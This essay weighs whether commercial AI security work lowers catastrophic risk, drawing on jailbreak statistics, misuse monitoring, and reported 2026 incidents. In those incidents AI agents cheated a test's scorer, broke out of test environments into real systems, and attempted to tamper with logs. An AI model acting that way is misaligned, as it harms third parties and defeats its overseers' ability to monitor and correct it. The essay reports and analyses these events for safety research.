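*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by FAR.AI, begins by noting that most plans for aligning advanced AI used one AI system, the helper, to train or check another, the main system. For example, a helper might learn from people's ratings which answers they like, then score far more of the main system's answers than people could read. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well. If a nonsensical answer earns a top score, training will tend to find it, and the main system will learn to fool the helper instead of doing what people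 want. This can happen without an outside attacker, because training itself searches for the helper's weaknesses.

Greater ability doesn't reliably remove such weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo, a program for the board game Go, that plays better than any human. The opponent used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The essay classed adversarial robustness as solved if attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if other weaknesses remained. It put the chance of a solution before AI transformed society at 20%, the chance of a later solution at 45%, and the chance of no solution at 35%.

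The danger is greatest when the main system trains on the helper's scores. A helper that only inspects the finished system is safer, because training doesn't reward the system for fooling it. But if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes the inspection, some of the danger returns.

If FAR.AI is right, research that stops people from fooling a company's chatbot could also make an AI overseer harder to fool. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* did not advise safety researchers to move into robustness in large numbers. It described the field as far from neglected, with only modest progress after a decade of work, and predicted much more funding once the economy depended on vulnerable AI. It favored alignment methods that would still work after a helper AI had failed. The essay therefore supports the overlap view about the value of the work, but the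 diversion thesis about who should do it.

One reader doubted that alignment needs robust helpers. The reader argued that if people keep rating new answers, they will mark down the nonsense and the helper will learn from those ratings, so a weak helper only needs more of them. A defender of the essay replied that it might need exponentially more. The reader's solution also depends on people noticing the nonsense, which gets harder as the main system's work becomes more complex.

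Since then, AI systems that check other AI systems have become part of developers' ordinary defences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it writes and pass worrying cases to more powerful automated investigators. A model that could fool the investigators would defeat the safeguard. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits did not detect the severe misalignment behind several break-ins by its models, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. The models may not have fooled the auditors, though. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which suggests that the earlier audits did not test the right situations.

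### Misuse through an interface

In 2023, supporters also argued that making AI models more resistant to attack would limit people's ability to use them to cause a catastrophe. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, but users can often get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In one test that year, automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded in 46.9% of attempts against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. Attackers can also fool an AI filter placed over the model. Businesses want the same resistance to attack, for example to keep a customer service bot from promising refunds.

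This argument depended on the most dangerous models staying behind a developer's interface, because anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals. One supporter also thought robustness should take up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work.

The main reply, developed in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, is that a developer could limit misuse even if its models remained easy to jailbreak. The developer would remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate model to people who needed that knowledge. Those users would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and might pay five times the usual price. Several AI monitors would score each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would ban anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the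 FBI.

Even quite poor monitors could catch a terrorist who needs to ask many questions. Suppose the terrorist needs answers to 100 questions and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, so the developer has about a 99.4% chance of catching the terrorist in time. The monitors in this example would wrongly flag only one innocent question in a thousand, few enough for people to check.

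The result depends heavily on the number of questions. If ten good answers were enough, the chance of catching the terrorist would fall to about 40%. The calculation also treats every question as a separate chance to catch the terrorist, but someone who found wording that fooled the monitors could reuse it. And among 200 such terrorists, one would probably avoid being caught. Redwood Research suggests that a developer with more than three open FBI investigations should substantially strengthen its monitoring or close the service. The plan does not address models whose weights are public.

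Robustness would still save money, because more reliable monitors leave less for people to read. A supporter of the original argument calculated that paying people $5 an hour to read every message would cost $6.25 a month for each ChatGPT subscriber, who was paying $20. Redwood Research agreed that robustness would help considerably. The two sides differed mainly over whether it was necessary and how many safety-motivated people should work on it. Redwood thought most of these people could do more good by working to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, though it expected this kind of monitoring work to carry over to AI control.

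The first prototype of Anthropic's weapons filters refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An improved version refused 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computing, in which a simple detector screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, and testers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight of their target questions.

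OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers of safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers over its conversations and applies stricter limits to riskier accounts. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one in twelve requests still got through, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, much as Redwood had proposed for biology.

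Commercial security work and catastrophic-risk work overlap more in the methods for resisting jailbreaks than in the weapons filters themselves. A developer can apply those methods to whatever it wants a model to refuse.

### Where the customer's version stops

A safeguard built for customers may not cover what happens inside the developer. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI had turned off its product safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the hack. If it is right, a defence already running in its products could have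 prevented at least one serious failure of control.

The table below compares six measures. The customer is a business that rents a model or an agent, and the catastrophic threat may be a foreign intelligence service or a capable misaligned model.

| Measure | What a customer needs | What a catastrophic threat requires | Where the customer's version stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | An agent can open only the files its task requires | No employee or model can release the weights or disable safeguards alone | At the customer's own systems and staff |
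| Logging | A record that explains a leak or a mistake | Prompt review of what models do in training, testing and internal use | At the customer's account, often with no review until something goes wrong |
| Sandboxing | Faulty or hijacked code can't reach company files | Containment of a model that can find unknown flaws in the sandbox | At ordinary attackers and accidents |
| Defence against prompt injection | Emails and web pages rarely redirect an agent | Near-certain protection for agents with dangerous access, and monitors that models can't fool | At instructions from outside, which leaves out a model's own bad aims |
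| Weight protection | A supplier that criminals can't easily rob | Protection against spies with years to prepare and help from insiders | At thefts that would hurt the supplier's business |
| Response to a misbehaving model | A way to pause a task and repair the damage | Authority to stop every copy and halt training, whatever the cost | At the customer's own task |

Sandboxing, or running a program in an isolated environment, is among the best cases for the overlap view. In three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its models reached the internet and broke into real systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards for the tests. A competent commercial security engineer knows how to look for that kind of misconfiguration.

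OpenAI's agents were a harder case, because they exploited security flaws to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were doing this. OpenAI has since redesigned its research networks so that a single breach should not be enough to reach the internet. A business that uses an agent to sort invoices would have little reason to pay for such a design.

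Similarly, companies can keep logs without reviewing them. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had transcripts of its tests but began reviewing them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. OpenAI had monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, a large expense for activity that no customer sees.

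When OpenAI's monitor stops Astra during a customer's task, a ChatGPT user may be asked to review the action, while an API task ends. Inside the company, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI also took a step no customer could have ordered and paused some of its training for two weeks.

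Customers have less reason to care about the weights. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, it began adding encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. Its existing security had presumably been enough for its business, but the new model's abilities required more.

Access controls, such as Anthropic's two-person rule for its model weights, carry over to catastrophic risk better than defences against prompt injection do. They carry over imperfectly, because a model only partly resembles a human insider. Defences against prompt injection reduce catastrophic risk mainly when a hijacked agent could do enormous damage.

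Most of the engineering behind access control, sandboxing and logging therefore also lowers catastrophic risk, provided that someone installs it around the most capable models. Some of the work on jailbreaks and prompt injection does too. Customers demand little work on stopping state spies or halting a dangerous model, so commercial work contributes little to either. Work that lowers catastrophic risk probably accounts for a minority of commercial AI security spending. About a third of the spending Gartner estimates for 2026 goes to securing AI applications and controlling how employees use AI, and most of that would do nothing to restrain a misaligned model inside the company that developed it.

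The share is much higher for security work that developers do on their own systems. But developers can staff that work quickly when they want to. After its incidents, Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to jobs focused mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A safety-motivated engineer would have contributed most by doing this work before July, when the developers had not yet seen the need for it.

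## How to test whether security work led to adoption

Suppose a safety-motivated engineer sells a developer tests for prompt injection, joins its security advisory panel two years later, and asks the developer to let outsiders inspect its internal models. The developer agrees. That alone doesn't show that her security work led to adoption. The developer might have invited her onto the panel because of a paper she wrote as a student, or agreed to the inspections because a model had just escaped from a test. It might also end the inspections after a month.

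Evaluators have the same difficulty when a charity claims credit for a new law. They can't observe what would have happened without the charity, and they rarely have enough similar cases for statistical analysis. One method they use instead is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000. The evaluator writes down each step by which the charity's campaign was supposed to work, looks for evidence that each step happened, and considers what else could explain the result. The conclusion is usually modest, for example that the campaign plausibly contributed to the law.

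Process tracing, a method from political science, helps to judge the evidence for each step. The investigator works out what traces a cause would have left, such as letters, drafts and meeting dates, and checks for them. If the engineer joined the panel after the developer had made its decision, her advice there can't have caused it. Checking the dates is called a hoop test, because failing it rules out an explanation but passing it adds little support. A memo in which the developer's head of security credits her proposal would be a smoking gun, and would nearly settle the matter. Not finding one means little, because people seldom write such memos.

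### The five questions

Applied to AI security, these methods lead to five questions.

1. Did customers already pay for the work?
2. Did it bring a seat, contract or invitation that the person or group did not hold before?
3. Did they use that position to ask for a catastrophe-specific measure?
4. Did a developer or government adopt the measure in a form that binds?
5. Would it have adopted the measure anyway, because of an incident, a law or other people?

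The influence thesis is supported only if the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. The last answer can also be a partial yes. If the developer would have accepted inspections anyway, but a year later or in a weaker form, the engineer deserves credit for the extra year or the added strength.

It matters whether customers paid for the work, because donors also fund people who advise AI developers, and those people's successes are not evidence that selling security wins influence. It also matters whether the seat was new, because well-connected people win security contracts more easily, so a contract may reflect influence they already had.

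People may also hold a seat for years without asking for anything their hosts dislike. Public requests are easy to confirm, but private ones leave few traces, so a lack of evidence for a private request is only weak evidence that nobody made it.

A measure is binding to the extent that a company would face consequences for dropping it. The EU's AI Act is strongly binding. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two (Fortune, 2026). A signed contract is binding until it expires. A published policy is somewhat binding if outsiders can see when the company breaks it, while a company can abandon a promise made on social media with few consequences.

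The overlap view doesn't depend on most of this chain. If a defence against prompt injection lowers catastrophic risk, it does so even if its inventor never gains access to executives. The diversion thesis gains support if the chain breaks anywhere after the first question, provided that someone else would have done the commercial work, as the model of developers' safety budgets predicts.

### Why adoption after an incident is weak evidence

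Incidents make the last question especially hard to answer, because they give developers a reason to adopt measures that someone may have been requesting for years. The invented numbers below illustrate the size of the problem.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the influence thesis is true of the engineer, meaning that her security work gave her real influence over the developer's decisions. Then one of the developer's models breaks into another company, and the developer adopts the inspections she wanted. If she had influence, this was 60% likely. If she had none, it was still 40% likely, because the incident alone put the developer under pressure. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief should become

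(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60%.

The same result appears with 200 hypothetical developers of this kind, half of which have an influential engineer. Sixty of the 100 with such an engineer adopt inspections, as do 40 of the 100 without one. Looking only at the 100 adopters would show that 60 had an influential engineer, which is not much more than half.

Adoption in a quiet year would be stronger evidence of her influence. If it were 15% likely with her influence and 3% likely without it, the observer's belief that she had influence would rise from 50% to 83%. Adoption is less likely in a quiet year either way, but how much the belief rises depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is five to one instead of three to two.

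Even when adoption followed an incident, documents can still provide evidence of the engineer's influence, for example by showing that the developer's managers were already working from her draft before the incident. If such a draft turns up in 30% of the cases where she had influence and 3% of the cases where she did not, finding one raises the probability that she had influence from 60% to 94%, while finding none lowers it only to 52%.

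Additional adoptions add less evidence when they share a cause. If three developers adopted the same measure for unrelated reasons, that would raise the belief that security work led to adoption from 50% to 77%. If all three were reacting to the same break-in, their adoptions would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face hack

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case because OpenAI called in outsiders of both kinds. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July it worked out what had happened, and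 it told the public the next day.

OpenAI then brought in advisers including CrowdStrike, a large commercial cybersecurity company, to validate its main findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. It asked two non-profits to assess how the models had behaved: Redwood Research, an AI control laboratory, and METR, which measures whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

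Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the work, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on the test and that about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

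In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded whether its safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

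So CrowdStrike, the commercial firm, was helping OpenAI identify fixes, while the two groups known for work on catastrophic risk had agreed not to judge those fixes.

METR and Redwood took no payment, which is their standard policy. But *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied credits for using its models, and that the investigators spent about $400,000 of them. They needed AI to help because the transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Some of the AI analysts sided with the agents they were studying and played down their misconduct.

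METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, with less publicity, and in November OpenAI began a larger programme of embedded assessments. The table compares the terms, as reported by the groups, OpenAI and the press.

| | Incident investigation | Monitoring review | Embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Six days on site, with a report on 26 August | 21 July to 11 August | Announced on 16 November |
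| Outsiders | Two people from METR and one from Redwood | One person from each | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation | Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and conversations with staff | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Depends on the task, and may include unreleased models, source code and training data |
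| Publication | A 91-page report, which noted any redaction important to its conclusions | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |

### What the outsiders asked for and what they got

METR had asked for much more than six days. In late July it proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the researchers would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take months.

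OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts and conversations with staff, but under its terms they could not judge the remedies. The November programme comes closer to METR's list because assessors may see training data and unfinished versions of models.

The monitoring review had clearer practical results. METR and Redwood found several flaws, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in its products, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Neither group has verified the fixes.

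Credit for OpenAI's other changes, such as its redesigned research networks and wider monitoring, is harder to assign. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the alignment methods it is now applying more widely were "in development well before the incident". OpenAI has a reason to say this, because it looks less careless if it was already working on the problem. If the claim is true, neither CrowdStrike nor the non-profits can take credit for those methods, though they might have helped to spread them.

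### Whether the investigators were independent

The investigators thanked OpenAI for its help and called the arrangement an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation. Others thought it set a poor precedent. One reader blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral investigator to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, required by law if companies refused. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly said that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft companies' systems even though those companies also have intellectual property to protect.

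The dispute grew when OpenAI announced the November programme. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

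OpenAI also fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the hack. He said Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

Refusing payment makes evaluators more independent, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite and what they may see. A non-profit that hopes to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a supplier that hopes to renew a contract. METR and Redwood were able to publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the agents' attempts to tamper with logs, because those findings fell within the agreed scope.

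### The two routes compared

CrowdStrike easily passes the first of the five questions, because businesses already pay for its products. It also had a commercial tie with OpenAI before the incident. In April, CrowdStrike launched a coalition that included OpenAI to help companies fix software flaws found by AI. This tie may have helped CrowdStrike win the invitation to advise OpenAI, but a company that has just had a serious breach would probably hire a well-known security firm anyway.

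There is little sign that CrowdStrike used this position to ask for a catastrophe-specific measure. At the company's conference in early September, chief executive George Kurtz said that security tools hadn't stopped the agents and that only their limited goal had prevented worse damage. He concluded that defenders needed the most advanced AI (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). At the same event, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would extend its security product to OpenAI's coding agents and use an OpenAI model in its own services. These are things customers want to buy. CrowdStrike may have recommended stricter measures in private, but it has never claimed to be safety-motivated. Its case therefore shows that commercial standing can give a firm access, but not how a safety-motivated firm would use that access.

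For METR and Redwood, the answer to the first question is no, because donors, not customers, had supported their work. OpenAI still involved them when it needed someone to explain its agents' reasoning, and both had relevant expertise. METR had already run pilot projects with OpenAI and several other developers, and in May it had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Redwood had done research on AI control.

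The incident explains part of the two outside groups' access, but probably not all of it. The monitoring review began on 21 July, the day after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The groups could hardly have negotiated access to the company's internal code overnight, so the arrangement was presumably already under way. Process tracing relies on dated evidence of this kind, which here suggests that OpenAI valued the groups' expertise before it had a public scandal to manage. Their invitation to investigate the incident is weaker evidence of influence, for the reasons shown in the arithmetic.

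Embedded assessment is a better test of whether anyone won a catastrophe-specific measure, because ordinary customers don't ask for outside researchers to look for signs that an unreleased model is working against its developer. Apollo best fits the influence thesis. It had a place inside OpenAI two months after its September pilot with the company and its call for embedded evaluators. But METR also got a place without selling security, and Apollo had tested models for dangerous behaviour as a non-profit long before it had products to sell. Apollo's commercial work may have helped, but it may not have been necessary.

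OpenAI also had plenty of other reasons to admit assessors:

- Anthropic had already promised to embed outside evaluators, and Altman's September pledge was a response.
- OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats as evidence that political pressure forced the company's hand.
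- Fifteen state attorneys general had written to demand more information about the hack, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, as CyberScoop reported in August.

California also sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack and dozens of other incidents. The lawsuit is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI had probably been negotiating with the assessors before California filed it, but legal pressure in general remains a plausible one. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered, so it is hard to credit any single group.

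The measure also binds OpenAI only weakly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for publication and resolving disputes, but calls the assessors a pilot group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI can decline to renew a pilot without breaking any law. At least in the United States, the public may not even learn of the next incident unless OpenAI chooses to disclose it. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, judge that the hack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws, which leaves disclosure voluntary.

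The case therefore counts against the claim that safety-motivated people need commercial security work to be heard, because groups working directly on catastrophic risk gained access to transcripts, code and staff, and found flaws that OpenAI says it fixed. It is weaker evidence against the claim that commercial work helps, since Apollo was also chosen and a single case can't show whether its commercial work improved its chances.

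The direct route may also be open to few people. OpenAI admitted three people to investigate the hack and chose four organisations for its November programme. A security engineer without METR's record in evaluation or Redwood's in AI control could not expect the same invitation. Her realistic alternative to a commercial job might be several years of donor-funded research, with no guarantee of being invited afterwards.

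## Would someone else have done the work?

If that engineer takes the commercial job, employers may end up with one more security engineer than they would otherwise have had, or with the same number. The model of developers' safety budgets assumed that they would hire somebody else if she didn't take the job. According to labour economics, she increases the number of security engineers by somewhere between zero and one on average, depending on how employers and other workers respond to changes in pay.

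### The displacement formula

Suppose a field employs *L* people, and one more person offers to work in it at the going rate. Employers now have slightly more choice, so pay falls by a tiny proportion, *x*. Lower pay encourages employers to hire. If *d* is the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which hiring rises when pay falls by 1%, they create *dLx* jobs. Lower pay also drives some people out of the field or stops them applying. If *s* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage of workers who go elsewhere when pay falls by 1%, then *sLx* people go elsewhere. The number of jobs created must equal the newcomer minus the people she displaces:

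*dLx* = 1 − *sLx*

Solving this gives *x* = 1 ÷ *L*(*d* + *s*), so the number of jobs created is

*dLx* = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*).

When someone takes a job, the number of people doing that work always rises by between zero and one, and by exactly half when the elasticities of labour supply and demand are equal, as 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains.

According to 80,000 Hours, the formula gives an average, so it can hold even though no company cuts its pay because one more person has applied. Most newcomers change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a job. If 1,000 newcomers would lead to 270 extra jobs, each adds 0.27 of a job on average, even though nobody can say which of them made the difference.

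Nobody has good estimates of the elasticities for AI security. The nearest substitutes come from *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, in which Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) modelled US computer scientists between 1994 and 2004. They put the long-run supply elasticity at about 5.4, which is high because people in other technical jobs can switch to computing and students can choose to study it. They could not estimate the demand elasticity, so they tried values from about 1.3 to 4.

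The table applies the formula to two markets, both with a demand elasticity of 2, from the middle of that range. The first uses the long-run supply figure. The second is a tight market, where employers can't quickly find more qualified people, and uses an invented supply elasticity of 0.5.

| | Loose market | Tight market |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of demand (*d*) | 2 | 2 |
| Elasticity of supply (*s*) | 5.4 | 0.5 |
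| Jobs added by one newcomer | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Other workers displaced | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Rise in pay if employers want 10% more staff | 1.4% | 4% |

A newcomer adds 0.19 to 0.43 of a job in the loose market and 0.72 to 0.89 in the tight one, across the range of demand elasticities. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave 0.2 to 0.8 as the usual range for ordinary job markets.

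Bound and colleagues also used their model to estimate what would have happened if US companies had been unable to employ more foreign computer scientists than they did in 1994. By 2004, Americans would have taken some of the jobs that foreigners held, and between 7% and 13.6% more Americans would have worked in the field. The other jobs would not have existed, so total employment would have been 3.8% to 9% lower.

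The formula fails where employers don't respond to pay. A company with a fixed number of posts hires the same number of people whoever applies, so a newcomer doesn't increase the total. Kuhn describes the opposite extreme, companies that hire everyone who meets their standard, where each qualified newcomer seems to add a whole job. One reader replied that such a company will raise its standard as more people enter its industry, so the newcomer still displaces someone, but later and less visibly.

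The formula also counts jobs but doesn't measure how well people do them. A safety-motivated engineer may be worth more than the person she displaced, even if hiring her adds no job.

### Why a tight market cuts both ways

When the job market is tight, most of the work a person does in a security job would not have been done without her, because few others could do it. But the shortage also makes neglected work harder to staff. If employers want 10% more security staff, pay rises by 4% in the tight market and by 1.4% in the loose one. A donor-funded group that has a fixed salary budget and matches the 4% rise must employ about 4% fewer people.

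Some people will stay in neglected work for less money because they care about it. 80,000 Hours makes this point about charities, and concludes that joining a charity probably adds between half a job and a whole job. By the same reasoning, leaving a charity removes at least half a job. Higher commercial pay will mostly attract people who were undecided. Some of them will be students who have never worked on catastrophic risk, so nobody will notice their absence.

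Comparing the two jobs means counting both what the neglected field loses and what security gains. Suppose that when an engineer leaves neglected work, that field loses 0.9 of a job (an invented figure). In the loose market she adds 0.27 of a security job, so that job would have to lower catastrophic risk 3.3 times as much as the neglected one to make up for the loss. In the tight market it would have to lower it only 1.1 times as much. These figures leave out any influence she gains. On these figures, the overlap view alone can't justify most moves into a loose market, since most commercial AI security spending does little about catastrophic risk.

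A tight labor market doesn't last, either. Bound and Morales (2016), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, say that the supply of scientists and engineers is inelastic in the short run, because more students must first earn degrees, but quite elastic over a longer period. If an engineer joins a tight field this year, most of the work she does now may therefore be work that would otherwise go undone. That share may be much smaller in five years, when graduates could have filled her place. If the important decisions about AI come within a few years, the short-run effect matters more.

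### Whether there is a shortage

For years, the best-known evidence of a shortage came from ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and that another 4.8 million were needed. The shortfall had grown by 19% in a year, while the workforce had grown by only 0.1%.

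Many people in the profession did not believe the second number. Bradbury (2024), in *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros*, reported anger among experienced people who couldn't find work. The operator of a security job board, writing in the newsletter The Human Element, had already mocked the previous estimate of 3,999,964 for its precision and suspected that the large share assigned to Asia came from population figures. Schneier, in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, doubted another, equally famous claim of 3.5 million vacancies. He quoted the security writer Ben Rothke, who said there was no shortage of generalists or middle managers.

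The critics had a good case, because ISC2's gap was the difference between the number of people organisations said they needed to be properly secure and the number then working, not a count of vacancies. A manager may believe that her team needs ten more people but have no money to hire any. Only jobs that employers will pay for count in the displacement formula.

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) dropped the estimate. ISC2 explained that its members now considered a shortage of skills more pressing than a shortage of staff. Of the 16,029 respondents, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was the most common need, at 41%. But 39% reported a hiring freeze and 24% layoffs in their security teams, and a third said their organisation lacked the budget to staff its team adequately.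 When limits like these keep a team from growing, a newcomer adds little to it.

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern among almost 1,000 respondents. When asked to choose, 60% said the bigger problem was not having the right staff, and 40% said it was not having enough staff. SANS sells security training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both gain if employers believe skills are the problem. However, ISC2 also dropped a headline figure that had brought it a lot of attention.

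Job advertisements, which don't depend on what managers say they need, suggest a loose job market for general staff. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, counts 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in four years. Postings are an imperfect measure because one advertisement may cover several jobs or none.

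The job market for AI security looks different. Help Net Security's *AI can’t fix cybersecurity’s hiring problem* (2026) reports SANS's finding that demand for specialists in new roles more than doubled in a year, and that experienced people remain the hardest to hire. Among organisations adding new kinds of role, 34% had filled posts for specialists in AI and machine-learning security and 32% had added AI security engineers. SANS's head of research found more than 2,500 advertisements in March for AI and machine-learning security engineers, a category that barely existed three years earlier.

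Pay would be a better test of a shortage, because employers who are short of people should bid it up. ISC2 lists stagnant wages among its members' complaints, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. But an average for the whole profession can't show what employers pay the few people who know how to attack a language model.

### A small field beside a large one

By one rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The count relied on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and much guesswork. It left out people at AI companies who spend only part of their time on safety, and later revisions have tended to raise such estimates, so the true number might be twice as high. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year.

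The AI companies employ few such people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also points out that the count comes with no definition of safety work, and that it combines about 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI.

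Cybersecurity thus employs about 5,000 people for each person in AI safety. If 100 people moved from AI safety to ordinary security work, AI safety would shrink by about 9% and cybersecurity would grow by at most 0.002%. AI security alone is a fairer comparison. It is far smaller than cybersecurity, but those 2,500 advertisements still outnumbered the people counted in AI safety the year before.

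Investors have made the imbalance worse. Software Strategies Blog (2026) calculated that ten startups selling security for AI agents had raised a total of $3.6 billion. Six companies announced $392 million in funding in one week around RSAC, the industry's main annual conference, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and security in all of 2025. Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* gives a smaller figure of more than $927 million in 2025 for a category called "AI Safety, Security and Assurance". Neither source is a neutral measure of the market, because the blog's total is one commentator's own addition and Paladin invests in the industry it describes.

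Founders can also hope to sell their companies. Buyers spent $96 billion on 400 deals across all kinds of cybersecurity in 2025, according to the investment bank Momentum Cyber. Software Strategies Blog reports that eight of the deals exceeded $1 billion.

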